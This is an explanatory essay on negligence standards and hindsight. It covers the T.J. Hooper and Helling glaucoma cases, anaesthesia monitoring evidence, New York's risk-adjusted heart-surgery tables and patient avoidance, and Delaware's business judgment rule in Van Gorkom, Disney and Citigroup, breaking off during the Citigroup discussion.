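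Peer learning is also not a reliable way to find unsafe doctors, which was one thing Congress wanted from peer review in 1986. A voluntary collection of interesting cases cannot show that one radiologist misses twice as many tumours as the others, so a department that drops scores still needs another way to find such a doctor.

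## Raising the standard after an accident: glaucoma tests and anaesthesia monitors

An accident sometimes shows that a profession's usual practice is not good enough. A court can then raise the standard of care in the case before it, so that a defendant who followed the usual practice has to pay damages. Or the profession can adopt a stricter standard for later patients, as Denning expected anaesthetists to do after the two men in Chesterfield were paralysed.

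### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the T. J. Hooper and the Montrose, left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in good weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last refuge before New York. The next day they ran into a gale off New Jersey. The last barge in each line sank, though the crews survived.

The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tugs with three barges each had left the same afternoon, and all took shelter behind the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard forecasts of increasing easterly winds. The captains of the Hooper and the Montrose had radios of their own, but neither set worked properly, and the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

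The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally provide radios. Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula for reasonable care, rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*). He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A radio cost little, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre in a storm. The tugs' owner had to share the loss with the owner of the barges, which were unfit for the voyage.

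The tug owner may have fallen behind its industry, even though lawyers cite the case for the principle that a whole industry can be negligent. In the trial court's opinion, *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, Judge Coxe relied on a captain's testimony that 90% of coastal tugs had radios, and found that their use was "almost" universal. Hand said that only one company supplied them. The two judges can both be right, because many of the radios belonged to the captains.

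The captains who took shelter had decided before the storm, so their decisions were also free of hindsight. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such evidence of what impartial experts thought at the time. The decisions were not fully independent, because two of the captains were partly following the tugs ahead. The captains of the Hooper and the Montrose also said that they would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecast, but by then they knew that two barges had sunk. Hand discounted one of these answers because the question had described the forecast as a "storm warning".

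### A disease in one patient in 25,000

Doctors usually had more protection than tug owners, because courts let them rely on professional custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court broke with that tradition. Barbara Helling first saw Dr Carey and his partner, both eye specialists, in 1959 for short-sightedness. She returned repeatedly with problems that they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, Carey measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and often has few symptoms until the damage is irreversible. She had lost nearly all her peripheral vision, and Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

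Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. Carey testified that glaucoma affected about one in 25,000 people in that age group, compared with 2% to 3% of people over 40. The jury found in the doctors' favour. The Supreme Court, quoting Hand's opinion about the tugs, ruled that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law and ordered a new trial only to set the damages.

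The court called the test simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive. It also said that the one young patient in 25,000 who has glaucoma is entitled to the same protection as an older patient. This second argument depends on hindsight, because the doctors could not know before testing which of their young patients had glaucoma. It would also justify testing everyone for any disease, however rare.

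A calculation with the Hand formula supports the ruling better. The court gave no price for the test, but *Physicians and Surgeons* (Peizer, 1975), a law review note on the case, found that optometrists around Seattle charged $5 to $10. Testing 25,000 young patients once would therefore cost $125,000 to $250,000 and find about one case. Under the formula, omitting the test is negligent if finding that case early prevents a greater loss, as it might for someone who would otherwise lose most of her sight by 32. Among people over 40, at a rate of 2%, finding a case takes about 50 tests and costs $250 to $500. The usual age limit was therefore a sensible place to start testing, but testing younger people was not necessarily a waste.

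But one test is not enough, because the disease can begin later. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, said that eye pressure is generally high for five to ten years before it does permanent damage. A test every five years between the ages of 20 and 40 would mean about four tests per patient and raise the cost of finding one case to between $500,000 and $1 million.

The court also overestimated the test. It said the test involved no judgment and would undoubtedly detect glaucoma. Peizer reports specialists' objections that a person can have high eye pressure without glaucoma or glaucoma without high pressure, and that one common instrument could scratch the eye. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of healthy young people have a high reading. Testing 25,000 of them would then produce about 500 false alarms for each real case. At $50 each, follow-up examinations would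 add $25,000 to each round of testing, which would not change the result much. Treating healthy people because of a high reading could cost far more. The court could have sent these questions to a new jury, with evidence from both sides, instead of deciding them itself.

Peizer also worried about how far the principle would extend. Doctors have many other simple and fairly cheap tests, including blood counts and urine analysis, and he estimated that a full set would cost each patient $150 to $300. He pointed out that courts had excused doctors for much larger risks, such as a roughly 1% chance of a drug reaction. That comparison is incomplete, because avoiding the reaction would have meant giving up the drug's benefits, while testing Helling's eyes would have cost a few dollars.

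Utter thought the court was imposing something close to strict liability. He objected that calling the doctors negligent put a "stigma of moral blame" on people who had taken all the usual precautions. He would have made them pay without finding them at fault, because they could have prevented the harm with a simple test and the patient was innocent. This is a more honest description of what happened, but the rule would be hard to extend to the rest of medicine. Peizer notes that a court would have to decide which bad results deserve compensation when a doctor takes a calculated risk to prevent something worse.

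### What became of the ruling

In 1975 Washington's legislature tried to undo the decision with a statute requiring patients to prove that a doctor had failed to use the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". A committee report said the bill was a response to *Helling* and would restore the earlier standard.

In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless held that the *Helling* rule had survived. Elisabeth Gates was 54 and had severe short-sightedness, which doubled her risk of glaucoma. Her doctor measured her eye pressure, which was borderline. He saw no damage to the optic nerve, but he neither dilated her pupils for a better view nor tested her field of vision. A second pressure reading was at the high end of normal. She returned 12 times over two years before the clinic diagnosed glaucoma, and she became functionally blind.

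The first opinion had overlooked cases like this one. Gates was given the supposedly definitive test, but her doctor still had to judge what the reading meant and whether to investigate further. There was evidence at the trial that eye pressure in early glaucoma can vary from normal to clearly abnormal within 24 hours.

The legislature had meanwhile passed another statute, which requires the care expected of a "reasonably prudent" health care provider "at that time". In a later case, *Harris v. Groth*, the court read these words as adopting the principle of *Helling*, according to LexPlug's summary. The attempt to restore professional custom as the test therefore failed, and FindLaw shows the same wording still in force in January 2025.

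Unlike Dr Graham with his cracked ampoules in 1947, Carey knew the danger, the test and the odds, so the court did not hold him responsible for something discovered later. But he could not have known that a court would reject his profession's usual way of weighing that danger, so he had no chance to comply with the new standard before it applied to him.

A court could avoid this unfairness by applying a new standard only to future cases. But then Helling would have received nothing, and later patients would have little reason to pay for a lawsuit challenging a careless custom. Applying the new standard to the current case rewards the person who exposed the problem, but makes a defendant who followed the old standard pay for it. This is less unfair when the defendant had warning, as the tugs' owner did from the widespread use of radio.

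### Learning from closed claims

American anaesthesiologists changed their standard without first needing to find a colleague negligent. In the early 1980s they made up about 3% of insured doctors but accounted for about 11% of the money insurers paid for patients' injuries. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) began collecting insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. Serious anaesthetic accidents are so rare that one hospital may see only a few, but a national collection can show what they have in common.

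Caplan and colleagues, in *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (1990), found breathing problems in 522 of 1,541 anaesthesia claims, and 85% of those patients died or suffered brain damage. In *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps* (1989), Tinker and colleagues reported that reviewers thought additional monitors could have prevented 346 of 1,097 injuries, or about 32%. The most useful pair was a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, and a capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath.

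The ASA adopted its first monitoring standards in October 1986, after Harvard's teaching hospitals had adopted their own in 1985. The ASA's standards required qualified staff to stay in the room throughout the anaesthetic and to keep checking the patient's oxygen, breathing and circulation. They encouraged pulse oximetry at first, and the ASA required it from 1990. Both claims studies were published too late to have prompted the original standards, but they strengthened the case for requiring oximeters.

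Claims are a poor basis for calculating risk, because they do not show how many similar operations went well. *Safety Persists as ASA Meeting Theme* (Holzman, Polk and colleagues, 1991) describes a study of 71 claims for eye injuries. The patient had moved during the anaesthetic in 21 of them, and none of the anaesthesiologists in those cases had used a nerve stimulator, which shows how well a muscle-relaxing drug is working. The study recommended using relaxants and monitoring their effect. But if anaesthesiologists rarely used stimulators in successful eye operations either, the lack of stimulators in the 21 cases is weak evidence of what caused the injuries. The stronger reason for the advice is that a properly relaxed patient cannot move.

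The reviewers also knew that the patient had been injured. Reviewers who know that a patient ran short of oxygen can easily conclude that an oxygen monitor would have saved that patient. Cheney, who led the claims project, also helped run the 1991 experiment on how a worse injury sways such reviews. The bias does less harm when reviews are used to choose future precautions, because a mistaken review may lead hospitals to buy a monitor they do not need but does not label a careful doctor negligent.

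### Did the monitors save lives?

Estimates of anaesthetic death rates depend heavily on which patients a study includes and how readily its reviewers attribute a death to the anaesthetic. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) gave the best-known figures, reporting that deaths had fallen from two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. In *Anesthesia Safety* (2002), Lagasse found about one anaesthesia-related death per 13,000 anaesthetics in his own hospitals' data and argued that the rate had not clearly fallen.

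Eichhorn's 1989 study of the Harvard hospitals looked only at fairly healthy patients, whose deaths are easier to attribute to anaesthesia. There were ten serious anaesthetic accidents in about 757,000 cases before the 1985 standards, and one in about 244,000 afterwards. All five deaths came before the change. The fall is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Even if the risk had not changed, there would have been about a one in five chance that no more than one of the 11 accidents would fall in the later period, and about a one in four chance that none of the five deaths would.

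The claims project later gave a more direct reason for doubt. In *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006), Cheney and colleagues found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell steadily between 1975 and 2000. Use of the two monitors rose from 6% of claims in 1985 to 70% in 1989, with no visible effect on the trend. But breathing problems became a less common cause of these injuries, as would be expected if the monitors worked. The study counted claims rather than operations, so it could not show how much the risk to patients had changed.

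A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Moller's team in Denmark ran one, described by Holzman and colleagues, that assigned 20,802 patients to anaesthesia with or without a pulse oximeter. Anaesthetists with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often. Staff who did not know which patients had been monitored with an oximeter recorded complications for a week. At least one complication occurred in 10% of the patients with oximeters and 9.4% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

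If the two groups were about equal in size, these figures are compatible with anything from 0.2 percentage points fewer complications with an oximeter to 1.4 points more. The trial is therefore good evidence that oximeters do not greatly reduce complications overall. But fewer patients with oximeters showed signs during surgery that the heart was short of blood (12, compared with 26 without). That difference may be real, but a trial that compares many outcomes is likely to find a few differences by chance.

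The trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths. If one patient in 10,000 dies from a problem with the anaesthetic and an oximeter prevents half of those deaths, a trial of this size would have, on average, about one such death without oximeters and half a death with them. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly a million patients. The trial also did not test the rest of the ASA's standards, such as the rule that someone qualified must stay in the room.

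So oximeters probably contributed less to safer anaesthesia than their reputation suggests, and better drugs, training and equipment may have contributed more. Requiring oximeters was still reasonable, because they are harmless, they plainly detect low oxygen, and they might prevent one of the worst disasters in medicine. The Washington court made a similar argument for testing Helling's eyes, and the evidence that patients benefit is not obviously stronger for oximeters than for glaucoma tests. But the oximeter requirement was much fairer, because anaesthesiologists had notice of it before anyone could fault them for ignoring it.

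### Improvements as evidence of past fault

A hospital that buys better monitors after an accident may worry that a lawyer will present the purchase as an admission of negligence. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely prevents this. A plaintiff cannot prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning by showing that the defendant later took a measure that would have made the injury less likely. Under this rule, if Duluth had hired a bridge operator after its flood, the bakery could not have used the hiring to prove that the city should have hired one earlier.

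The official notes to the rule give two reasons. The first is that a repair is weak evidence of fault, because careful people also make changes after an accident. The notes quote an 1869 English judgment by Baron Bramwell, one of the judges in the flour barrel case, who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". But weak evidence can still be relevant, so the notes put more weight on the second reason, which is to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

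The second reason assumes that defendants know the rule and would otherwise delay repairs. Some might, but many would make the repair anyway, because leaving a known danger in place risks more accidents and much worse lawsuits. The rule helps prevent hindsight bias even if that assumption is wrong, because a juror who sees the safer version will find it hard to imagine how reasonable the old one looked before the accident.

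A court may still admit evidence of the improvement for another purpose, such as showing who controlled the property or, if the defendant disputes it, that the precaution was feasible. If Duluth had claimed that it could not find anyone to operate the bridge in winter, the bakery could have responded with evidence of the later hiring. A court may also admit an improvement to contradict a witness, but judges have to keep this exception narrow, because almost any defendant will testify to having been careful and the exception would otherwise apply in almost every case.

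Many federal courts also allow evidence of an investigation after an accident, as opposed to the changes that resulted from it. A hospital may therefore need the separate confidentiality rules for peer review to keep its investigation's findings out of court. Most federal courts do not apply Rule 407 to changes made by someone other than the defendant, so the rule would not necessarily keep out a professional body's new standard. A judge could still exclude the standard as irrelevant or misleading if it did not exist when the patient was injured.

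New York's highest court dealt with a similar problem in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982). Vincent Trimarco was badly cut in 1976 when the glass door of his bathtub shattered. A law in force since 1973 required safety glass in new installations, but it did not cover his older door. The court ordered a new trial because the jury should not have heard about that law. It did allow evidence that landlords had commonly used safety glass for replacements for many years. The jury could therefore decide that the door, though reasonable when the landlord installed it, had become unreasonable to keep by 1976.

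## Judging doctors by results: New York's heart surgery tables

Since 1990, New York State has openly judged heart surgery by how many patients die, the kind of judgment by results that courts try to avoid. In 1988 its health commissioner saw figures showing that death rates after heart surgery differed widely between hospitals, according to a history of the programme by Hannan and colleagues. Nobody knew whether the hospitals with the highest death rates were giving poor care or treating sicker patients, so the state set up a registry of heart operations in 1989 to find out.

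New York published hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992 (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, *Is More Information Better?*, 2003). It later did the same for cardiologists who perform angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery from the inside through a thin tube.

### Adjusting for risk

A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them, so a comparison of raw death rates would be unfair. The New York State Department of Health explains its solution in *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018). Hospitals report about 40 characteristics of each patient, such as age and kidney failure. A statistical model based on thousands of recent operations turns these into a probability that the patient will die in hospital or within 30 days. The department adds up the probabilities for all of a surgeon's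 patients to get the expected number of deaths, then calculates:

risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

Suppose two surgeons each perform 200 bypass operations. All of Surgeon A's patients have a predicted risk of death of 1%, so A has 2 expected deaths. Three patients die, a raw rate of 1.5%. Half of Surgeon B's patients have a risk of 1% and half have a risk of 5%, so B has 6 expected deaths. Five die, a raw rate of 2.5%. The adjusted rate is actual deaths divided by expected deaths, multiplied by the state average, which was 1.54% for bypass surgery in 2013–2015. A's adjusted rate is 3/2 × 1.54%, or 2.31%, and B's is 5/6 × 1.54%, or 1.28%, so B has the better adjusted rate despite the higher raw rate.

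If one more of A's patients had survived, A's adjusted rate would have equalled the state average. Chance matters even more for a surgeon who performs only 100 operations a year. If each patient has a 1.54% risk of dying, an average surgeon has about a one in five chance of losing no patients that year, and about the same chance of losing three or more.

The department therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rate, and marks a surgeon as worse than average only if the whole interval is above the state average. One surgeon in the 2013–2015 tables had 2 deaths in 103 bypass operations at one hospital. The adjusted rate was 1.48%, with an interval from 0.17% to 5.36%, so the surgeon's true rate could have been anywhere from a ninth of the state average to more than three times it. Another surgeon lost 7 patients in 189 bypass operations, an adjusted rate of 3.70%. The department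 did not mark that rate, because its interval started at 1.48%, below the state average, but it did mark the surgeon's combined rate for bypass and valve operations as worse than average.

This caution protects unlucky surgeons, but it makes dangerous ones hard to find. A surgeon whose patients are no sicker than average but die at twice the average rate would be marked only after five deaths in 100 operations, which would happen in about one year in five. Combining three years of results, as the state does for surgeons, raises the chance of detection to a little under half.

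### Did the tables save lives?

Death rates fell quickly after the programme began. Hannan and colleagues (1994) studied all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery without other major heart surgery in New York from 1989 to 1992. The in-hospital death rate fell by about a fifth, from 3.52% to 2.78%. Patients were recorded as sicker over the same period, so the risk-adjusted rate fell by more, from 4.17% to 2.45%, or 41%. About half of the improvement therefore depends on how accurately hospitals recorded their patients' condition. A hospital that starts recording kidney disease more thoroughly raises its expected deaths, which lowers its adjusted rate even if no fewer patients die. The state checks samples of medical records partly for this reason.

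Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, compared New York with the rest of the country using data from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that covers most older Americans. Between 1987 and 1992, the death rate within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. They found no sign that New York's surgeons were turning elderly patients away. The share of patients who left the state for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass.

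Massachusetts did about as well without publishing such tables. In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, Ghali, Ash and colleagues found that the state's risk-adjusted death rate fell by 35% between 1990 and 1992, and by 42% by 1994. Bypass surgery was becoming safer anyway, so the tables explain at most part of New York's improvement.

Patients' choice of better surgeons probably explains little of it. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* (2006) describes a study in which patients of highly rated surgeons or hospitals were about half as likely to die as patients of poorly rated ones. The ratings were therefore informative, but the researchers found no evidence that patients were using them. Surgeons with the highest death rates, however, were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice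 after each release, according to *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*. Some were probably dangerous, but with such wide intervals, others may only have been unlucky.

### Why it pays to refuse a patient

A patient whom every surgeon refuses never appears in the surgical tables, even if the patient dies as a result. If the predicted risks were correct, a surgeon would on average gain nothing by refusing anyone. But Dranove and colleagues point out that doctors know more about their patients than any database records. For example, the registry may show that a patient has diabetes without fully capturing how severe it is.

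Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 2 were expected to die and 2 did, and could accept ten more. The model estimates each new patient's risk of death at 5%, but the surgeon can see that it is really 15%. Accepting all ten would add 0.5 expected deaths and an average of 1.5 actual deaths. The surgeon's adjusted rate would rise from 1.54% to about 2.16%, with no change in skill. If four of the ten would die without surgery, refusing them all would protect the surgeon's record but lead to an average of 2.5 more deaths than operating.

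Dranove and colleagues give two more reasons, which apply even if surgeons have no private information. Skill probably matters less with healthy patients, so a weak surgeon can look almost as good as a strong one by avoiding sick patients. Surgeons may also fear bad luck more than they value good luck, because a few unexpected deaths can ruin a reputation. High-risk patients make a surgeon's results much less predictable. One patient with a 50% risk of death adds as much random variation to a surgeon's total deaths as about 16 patients with an average risk.

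### The evidence that doctors avoided risk

Many doctors admit that the tables influence them. *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (2005) describes an anonymous survey of the cardiologists included in New York's most recent angioplasty report. Of those who replied, 79% agreed that the published figures had influenced, "in certain instances", whether they performed an angioplasty, and 83% agreed that patients who might benefit from one may not receive it as a result. Some 85% thought that the risk adjustment did not adequately protect doctors who took riskier cases. These answers do not show how often doctors refused patients, since "in certain instances" could mean a single case. Doctors who dislike the tables also have a reason to emphasise the harm.

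A study of surgery patients cannot measure avoidance well, because it leaves out the people surgeons refused. Dranove and colleagues instead examined the records of about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had an operation, because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had begun publishing similar tables, with the rest of the country. They used each patient's hospital costs in the previous year to measure how sick the patient already was.

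Between 1990 and 1994, the cost of bypass patients' care in the year before surgery fell by 7% in the two reporting states and hardly changed elsewhere. For heart attack patients, previous-year costs rose by similar amounts in both groups (8.5% and 9.4%). So surgeons in the reporting states were operating on healthier people, even though the heart attack patients there were not healthier. Heart attack patients in those states became slightly more likely to have a bypass, which fits Peterson's finding, but the increase was confined to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, the proportion who had an angioplasty within a year fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 8.8%.

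The sicker patients also fared worse. About two more in every 100 returned to hospital with heart failure within a year, compared with a base rate of 9.4%, and slightly more had another heart attack. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. Healthier patients gained little from their extra operations.

When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as earlier researchers had, they found that the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this to healthier patients being chosen for the operation, not to better surgery. Hannan and Peterson had both found that New York's bypass patients were getting sicker, which seems to contradict this explanation. But their studies ended in 1992, the year the state first published surgeons' results, and Hannan's data came from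 the hospitals that the state was assessing.

The estimated harm is surprisingly large. Heart failure increased more than angioplasties fell, so missed procedures alone can hardly explain the increase. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays in treatment and other changes in care also contributed. They covered no more than the first four years of the tables, too short a period to measure any benefits that took longer to appear. They did find one immediate benefit, that sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals. Their evidence that surgeons avoided sick patients is stronger than their evidence that more patients died as a result.

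The state's own account of the programme's benefits does not rule out the same worry. The department reports that hospitals have "refined patient criteria" in response to the results. This could mean that hospitals decline operations that would do no good, or that they decline patients who might worsen their death rates. We can't tell which from the death rate after surgery, because it excludes patients the hospital declined.

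### Leaving out the riskiest patients

Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts pump too little blood to keep their blood pressure up, were among those most at risk of being refused surgery. An operation may be their best chance of survival, but many die anyway, and the registry data do not always show how great the risk was. New York began leaving these patients out of the published figures on a trial basis in 2006 and made the change permanent in 2008, according to Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016). This removed 610 operations, or 1% of the total, from the 2013–2015 surgery tables.

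A study by McCabe and colleagues, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, examined 45,977 heart attack patients with shock in New York and four other states between 2002 and 2012. After the change, New York's doctors became much more willing to reopen these patients' arteries but still did so less often than doctors in states without public reporting, according to Zimmet's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*. Deaths among New York's shock patients fell by 24%, according to Periop Leader (2016), though general improvements in treating shock may account for some of this.

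The remaining gap may reflect old habits or continuing fear. A later study of New York's angioplasty registry, reported by Healio (2017), found that including shock patients did not significantly change the risk-adjusted death rates of hospitals or doctors. Cardiologists may have overestimated the danger to their records. But even if the effect across the state is small, one unexpected death can double the rate of a doctor with few patients.

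Excluding patients also leaves the public uninformed about how well hospitals treat them, and it rewards doctors for classifying borderline patients as in shock. Another approach is to count deaths among everyone with an illness, not just those who had a particular operation, so that a hospital cannot improve its figures by admitting a patient and then refusing surgery. California and Wisconsin published such tables in the early 1990s, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that they changed who received surgery. This finding is encouraging but weak evidence for the approach, because those tables used less detailed data and may have had little influence on doctors.

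Death rates after angioplasty may also be a poor measure of a doctor's skill, even if they were perfectly adjusted for risk. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI*, a review of 1,163 deaths, cites recent research showing that most patients who die after the procedure die because they were already very ill, and few die from a complication of it.

### The programme today

New York still publishes results for hospitals and individual doctors every year, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. But NYPIRG, a New York advocacy group, complained in November 2026 that the state's hospital comparisons were hard to find and went no further than 2024.

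Research since the early studies has not resolved the disagreement. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) notes that reviews mostly find that public reporting helps and may reduce deaths, but that the studies they cover differ greatly. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds modest improvements in some outcomes, but also avoidance of high-risk patients. It calls for experts to help interpret the figures and favours using them to improve care rather than to punish surgeons. This review is more useful as a summary of the debate than for settling it, because it did not formally assess the quality of the studies it covered.

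New York already does some of what they recommend. A committee of heart specialists reviews the results and identifies hospitals and surgeons that may need attention. It has visited some hospitals and advised some to bring in outside consultants. At University Hospital in Brooklyn, 6 of 36 bypass patients died in 2015, although their recorded condition predicted fewer than one death. Bad luck is very unlikely to produce a difference that large at any of the 38 hospitals. The difference is a good reason to inspect the hospital, and only an inspection could show whether the cause was the surgeons' decisions, the care after surgery or risks that the registry missed.

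## The business judgment rule: Disney and Citigroup

Company directors are treated in almost the opposite way to New York's heart surgeons. Under the business judgment rule, American courts won't hold directors liable for a decision that fails if they were informed, acted honestly and had no personal stake in it. Courts usually won't ask whether the decision was sensible. The leading version of the rule comes from Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American companies. Lawsuits against directors there begin in the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury.

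### The rule and its conditions

The rule is a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue have to rebut it, and they can challenge any of its conditions.

The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that if most of the directors had a conflicting interest in a transaction, they generally have to prove that it was entirely fair to the company. Suppose a company pays $10 million for land that its shareholders think is worth $7 million. If a stranger sold the land, the shareholders cannot win just by showing that the price was too high, but if the directors sold it, they have to justify the price. In March 2025, Delaware made it easier for conflicted transactions to avoid fairness review when independent directors or shareholders approve them. It did not change the standard for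 directors without a conflict.

Bad faith also defeats the presumption. It includes intending to break the law, acting for some purpose other than the company's interests, and knowingly ignoring a duty.

The remaining condition is that directors inform themselves before deciding, by considering the important information reasonably available to them. Courts look at how long the directors had, what they read, how critically they examined it and whether they took expert advice. Directors fail this condition only if they were grossly negligent, meaning that their preparation fell far below what a careful person would have done.

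If the directors pass, the court does not review the decision itself. Chancellor William Allen, then the head of the Court of Chancery, said in the 1996 *Caremark* case that a judge who thinks a decision "stupid" or even "egregious" has no ground for holding directors liable if they used a rational process or made a good-faith effort to serve the company. Under the business judgment rule, a court asks only whether the directors made a reasonable effort to learn about matters such as the cost of a precaution and the expected loss, and it is lenient about what counts as reasonable. It does not compare the two itself, as it would under Judge Hand's formula.

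### A good price and a bad process

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors lost the rule's protection even though their shareholders had done well. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, was approaching retirement. In September 1980 he proposed selling the company to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, for $55 a share, or $690 million. The shares were trading at about $38. According to the court's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, Van Gorkom chose $55 after working out how much a buyer could borrow and repay from the company's earnings, and nobody had calculated what the company was worth.

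Pritzker demanded an answer within three days. The directors came to a Saturday meeting, most without knowing its purpose, and listened to Van Gorkom for 20 minutes. They had no written summary of the deal and no valuation. The chief financial officer said that $55 was at the beginning of the range of fair prices, but that his studies were not a valuation. The directors approved the sale after two hours. Van Gorkom signed the contract that evening at a party for the opening of Chicago's opera season, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

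Holders of 69.9% of the shares later voted for the sale, and holders of 7.25% voted against. The trial judge cleared the directors, partly because of the high price and the months in which someone else could have offered more. A majority of the Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision and found the directors grossly negligent. It judged their September decision only on the information reasonably available at that meeting, not on anything they learned afterwards. The premium over the market price did not excuse them either, because the directors themselves had long believed that the market undervalued the shares.

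Judging a decision by what was known at the time therefore means ignoring good results as well as bad ones. The lack of a better offer was weak evidence that $55 was a fair price, because the contract with Pritzker discouraged rival bidders. One potential bidder refused to make an offer unless Trans Union first cancelled that contract. Even a perfect test of the price would not have shown that the directors knew anything about the company's value when they voted.

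The *Van Gorkom* ruling alarmed companies, and the cost of insuring directors soared. Delaware's legislature responded with Section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies adopted such a clause, so shareholders who prove gross negligence now usually recover nothing from the directors. Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as the one case in which Delaware courts have made directors without a conflict of interest pay for a lack of care, and calls it doubtful that a court would do the same on those facts today.

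### Disney: $130 million for 14 months' work

The Walt Disney Company's directors also approved an expensive contract after little discussion, but they won in court. In 1995 the chief executive, Michael Eisner, chose Michael Ovitz as president. Ovitz ran a talent agency, had never been an executive of a publicly owned entertainment company, and had been Eisner's friend for more than 25 years. He did badly and left after about 14 months with about $130 million in severance, and shareholders sued.

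Chancellor William Chandler refused to dismiss the case in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2003). At that stage he had to assume that the shareholders' account was true. They alleged that the board's compensation committee approved the main terms of Ovitz's contract at a meeting of less than an hour, after seeing only a rough summary. They said the committee spent more time discussing a $250,000 fee for a director who had helped recruit Ovitz. They also alleged that nobody gave the committee a table showing what it would cost to fire Ovitz.

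Such a table would have shown an alarming payout. If Disney dismissed Ovitz for anything short of gross negligence or serious misconduct, the final contract gave him the rest of his five years' salary, $7.5 million for each remaining year, a further $10 million, and immediate rights to options on three million shares. A pay expert later said that the contract was worth most to Ovitz if he left early. Chandler thought these allegations described directors who had made no business judgment at all, which could amount to bad faith.

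Hindsight matters less here than in most failed decisions. The directors could not have known that Ovitz would fail so quickly, but before he signed, anyone with the contract and a few assumptions about Disney's share price could have estimated what an early failure would cost the company.

The trial lasted 37 days. In 2005 Chandler ruled for the directors on every claim, although he found that their conduct fell significantly short of best practice (Cadwalader, *The Disney Decision*, 2005). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his ruling in June 2006, calling the directors' decisions "protected business judgments" (Morris James, *Disney Ruling Affirmed*, 2006). The court also rejected the argument that deciding without adequate information and deliberation is bad faith in itself (Perkins Coie, 2006). Accepting that argument would have let shareholders avoid the charter exemption by describing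 carelessness as bad faith.

But the directors did not win only because of the exemption. Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* points out that the Supreme Court first found that they had met the ordinary duty of care. This is hard to reconcile with *Van Gorkom* if the only test is how well the directors prepared. The stakes explain part of the difference, since hiring one executive is a smaller decision than selling the company. The rest probably reflects a change of attitude in Delaware's courts, which have kept the doctrine of *Van Gorkom* but apply it less strictly.

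### Citigroup: a huge loss is not a failure to monitor

Citigroup's shareholders tried to avoid the rule by claiming that the directors had failed in their duty to monitor the company. The bank had about $55 billion in investments backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. When the housing market fell, the bank reduced the stated value of its assets by $18.1 billion in the last quarter of 2007 alone.

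Allen had set out that duty in *Caremark*, where employees of a healthcare company had allegedly broken a federal law on payments for referrals. The duty is deliberately hard to breach. Directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting problems, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job.

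The shareholders listed many warning signs that they said the directors must have ignored. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the housing market was nearing the end of a speculative bubble. A year later a leading subprime lender closed all 229 of its retail offices, and in August 2007 two Bear Stearns hedge funds went bankrupt.

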